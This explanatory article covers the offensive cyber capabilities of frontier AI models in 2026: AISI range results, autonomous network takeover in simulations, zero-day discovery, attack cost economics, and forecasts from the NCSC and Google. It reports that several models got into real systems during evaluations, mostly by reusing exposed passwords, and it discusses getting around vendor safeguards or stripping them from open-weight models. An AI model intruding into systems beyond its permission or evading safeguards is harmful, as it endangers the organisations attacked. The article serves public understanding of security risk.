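Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *‘It’s here’* that Anthropic called the model so "strikingly capable" at hacking and security work that the company could release it only to a small group of trusted organisations.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had access. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next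 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A later version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long an expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. However, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the measure is least precise for the strongest models.

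On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a harder range than The Last Ones. The Last Ones is weakly defended and contains a route that its builders deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to find its own. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful attempt cost about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

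AISI found that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Google's January 2025 prediction was about the LLMs of that time, and this result is a good reason not to apply it to today's models.

The result doesn't show that the models can do something no human attacker can, because the test compared them only with one another. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started as if they already had a foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one.

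Tests on real products have found clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so people may misjudge what a model will find difficult.

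GPT-6 Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Experts led that testing, so it doesn't show what a beginner would have achieved with the model.

"Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cyber risk. It applies to a model that, without human help, can either find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating, especially on the second point. Google had found no novel capabilities among Gemini's users in 2025, and less than two years later its rival OpenAI was classifying its own models as capable of novel attacks.

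### Why tests run ahead of attacks

AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for the public. An attacker who wants the same help has to get around those safeguards, buy illicit access, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and can often remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was longer, at six to ten months. If the newer gap held for GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September 2026, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its findings don't predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps.

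Attackers need time to build a model into working tools. Victims then have to notice the attack, and investigators have to reconstruct it before they can publish anything. A field report may therefore describe what models could do many months earlier.

Real networks also have people defending them. No security team was watching Zero Energy, and models on The Last Ones faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This affects how to interpret a success rate. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts needs between three and four attempts on average to succeed once, and in a simulation the failures use only computing time. On a real network, a failed attempt can alert defenders, who may change passwords or disconnect machines before the next attempt.

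But the tests can understate what models can do. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and found that Mythos kept making progress on The Last Ones as its computing budget grew. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most of them used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases don't show that models need new techniques to get into real systems.

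### How lower costs could change hacking

The Google DeepMind researchers considered speed and scale significant benefits. They argued that the main risk from AI in hacking is a sharp fall in the cost of work that has been slow, expensive or dependent on experts. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. High costs have kept many people from attempting complex attacks, so a large enough fall in cost also lets more people attempt them.

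To find where AI would matter most, the researchers chose seven common types of attack and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They used Mandiant's records of past attacks and asked experts to estimate relative costs. They compared their approach to the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, with attacks in place of the goods. If AI halves the cost of a stage that accounts for little of the total, the total hardly changes, but a modest saving at a bottleneck could make the whole attack much cheaper.

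Suppose a criminal spends $10,000 on each attack tailored to a single victim, and one attack in ten succeeds. AI then cuts the cost of each attack to $500. These figures are invented.

| Target | Takings if the attack succeeds | Average takings per attempt | Average profit at $10,000 | Average profit at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $190,000 | $199,500 |
| Medium-sized manufacturer | $300,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $29,500 |
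| Small law office | $40,000 | $4,000 | −$6,000 | $3,500 |
| Dental practice | $10,000 | $1,000 | −$9,000 | $500 |
| Household | $2,000 | $200 | −$9,800 | −$300 |

At $10,000 per attempt, a target has to yield more than $100,000 to be worth attacking. At $500, it has to yield only more than $5,000. The large company was always worth attacking, and the criminal's profit from it rises by only 5%. The law office and the dental practice become profitable targets, although the attack hasn't changed. Small businesses greatly outnumber large ones, and many may have been safe from tailored attacks only because attacking them was unprofitable. A productivity gain can therefore make an attack newly practical at scale.

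The illustration assumes AI reduces every part of the cost, which is unlikely. Criminals also have to negotiate with victims and move stolen money without getting caught. Suppose those tasks account for $4,000 of the original $10,000, and AI makes everything else free. A target would then have to yield more than $40,000 to be profitable. The criminal would only break even on the law office and lose money on the dental practice.

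Better defences have a similar effect. If they cut the chance of success from 10% to 1%, a $500 attack must bring in more than $50,000 each time it succeeds to make a profit on average. Basic security can therefore still protect a small business from cheap attacks, provided it stops most of them.

Computing costs are already low. AISI estimated that a long run on its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the other two, and the estimates don't cover the rest of a criminal's work. But at $1.19 a run, an attacker can afford many failed attempts if nobody is monitoring for them.

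### Forecasts from the NCSC and Google

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, took a position close to Google's in May 2025. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected AI to make attacks more frequent and more damaging by improving existing techniques, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would still have to be involved.

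John Hultquist of GTIG sounded much more alarmed a year later, when Google announced the zero-day exploit it linked to AI. He told O'Brien, "The era of AI-driven vulnerability and exploitation is already here."

Hultquist and the NCSC disagree less than their tone suggests. The agency also thought it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days by 2027. But it expected only highly capable states to benefit fully from AI in advanced operations in the near term, while Hultquist was talking about criminals. The advantage he saw for them was speed, which is still a productivity gain.

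The NCSC's forecast about automation looks weaker. The Astra models solved the Zero Energy simulation without human help, and exploit_agent, the system in Google's November 2026 report, automated the start of real intrusions. Both came closer to a fully automated attack than a reader of the forecast would have expected by the end of 2026, although a simulation and a partly automated attack are not quite what the agency considered unlikely.

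On November 24, 2026, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency added that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. A week later it called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This doesn't contradict the November statement, because it describes what the best models could do in a test rather than what attackers were using.

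### Huntley's case for defenders

Attackers have traditionally had an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. In the 2024 talk that Nikkei Asia described, Huntley said AI might change this balance. He was "optimistic" about using AI for defence and gave three reasons.

His first argument was that defenders have better data. Google and other technology companies hold huge amounts of security data, which AI can use to recognise attacks. Defenders probably do have better data for spotting intruders, but their advantage is smaller in finding software flaws, since attackers can also study open-source code and published patches. Some defenders also have a temporary advantage from early access to the best models. Anthropic gave Mythos to companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft so that they could secure important software before attackers had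 anything similar.

Huntley also expected AI to be an equaliser that would give many more organisations access to strong defences. In one small example of AI helping a defender, AISI staff spent two weeks using advanced models to examine a test copy of their own research platform, and found a cloud setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But AISI employs security experts, which small businesses usually lack. In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and expected a divide between organisations that kept up with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that did not.

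The third reason was automation at scale. If AI defences run around the clock inside widely used platforms, even an organisation with no security staff can respond quickly. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, was more pessimistic in September 2026. According to Martin, Chismon argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake may lose one opportunity, whereas a hospital's agent could interrupt treatment by wrongly disconnecting a system.

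Evidence from 2026 supports Huntley's view most strongly on finding and fixing flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

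That comparison is encouraging but incomplete. Google's count of exploited zero-days had already jumped in August, and the NCSC reported its rise in AI-assisted attacks only three weeks after Horne spoke. Finding and fixing flaws faster also doesn't remove the delay before users install a patch, and exploit_agent took advantage of that delay. By May 2025 the time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited had already shrunk to days, according to the NCSC. In December 2026 the agency was urging organisations to patch within hours.

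Huntley's argument is most convincing for large platforms, which can often install updates for their users automatically. Other organisations have to test a patch first, or interrupt their work to install it. Some run equipment so old that its maker no longer issues patches. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

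Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told O'Brien that AI would make people safer from routine attacks in the long term. But he thought that securing the world's existing software could take years and that "the world might actually be more dangerous" in the meantime.
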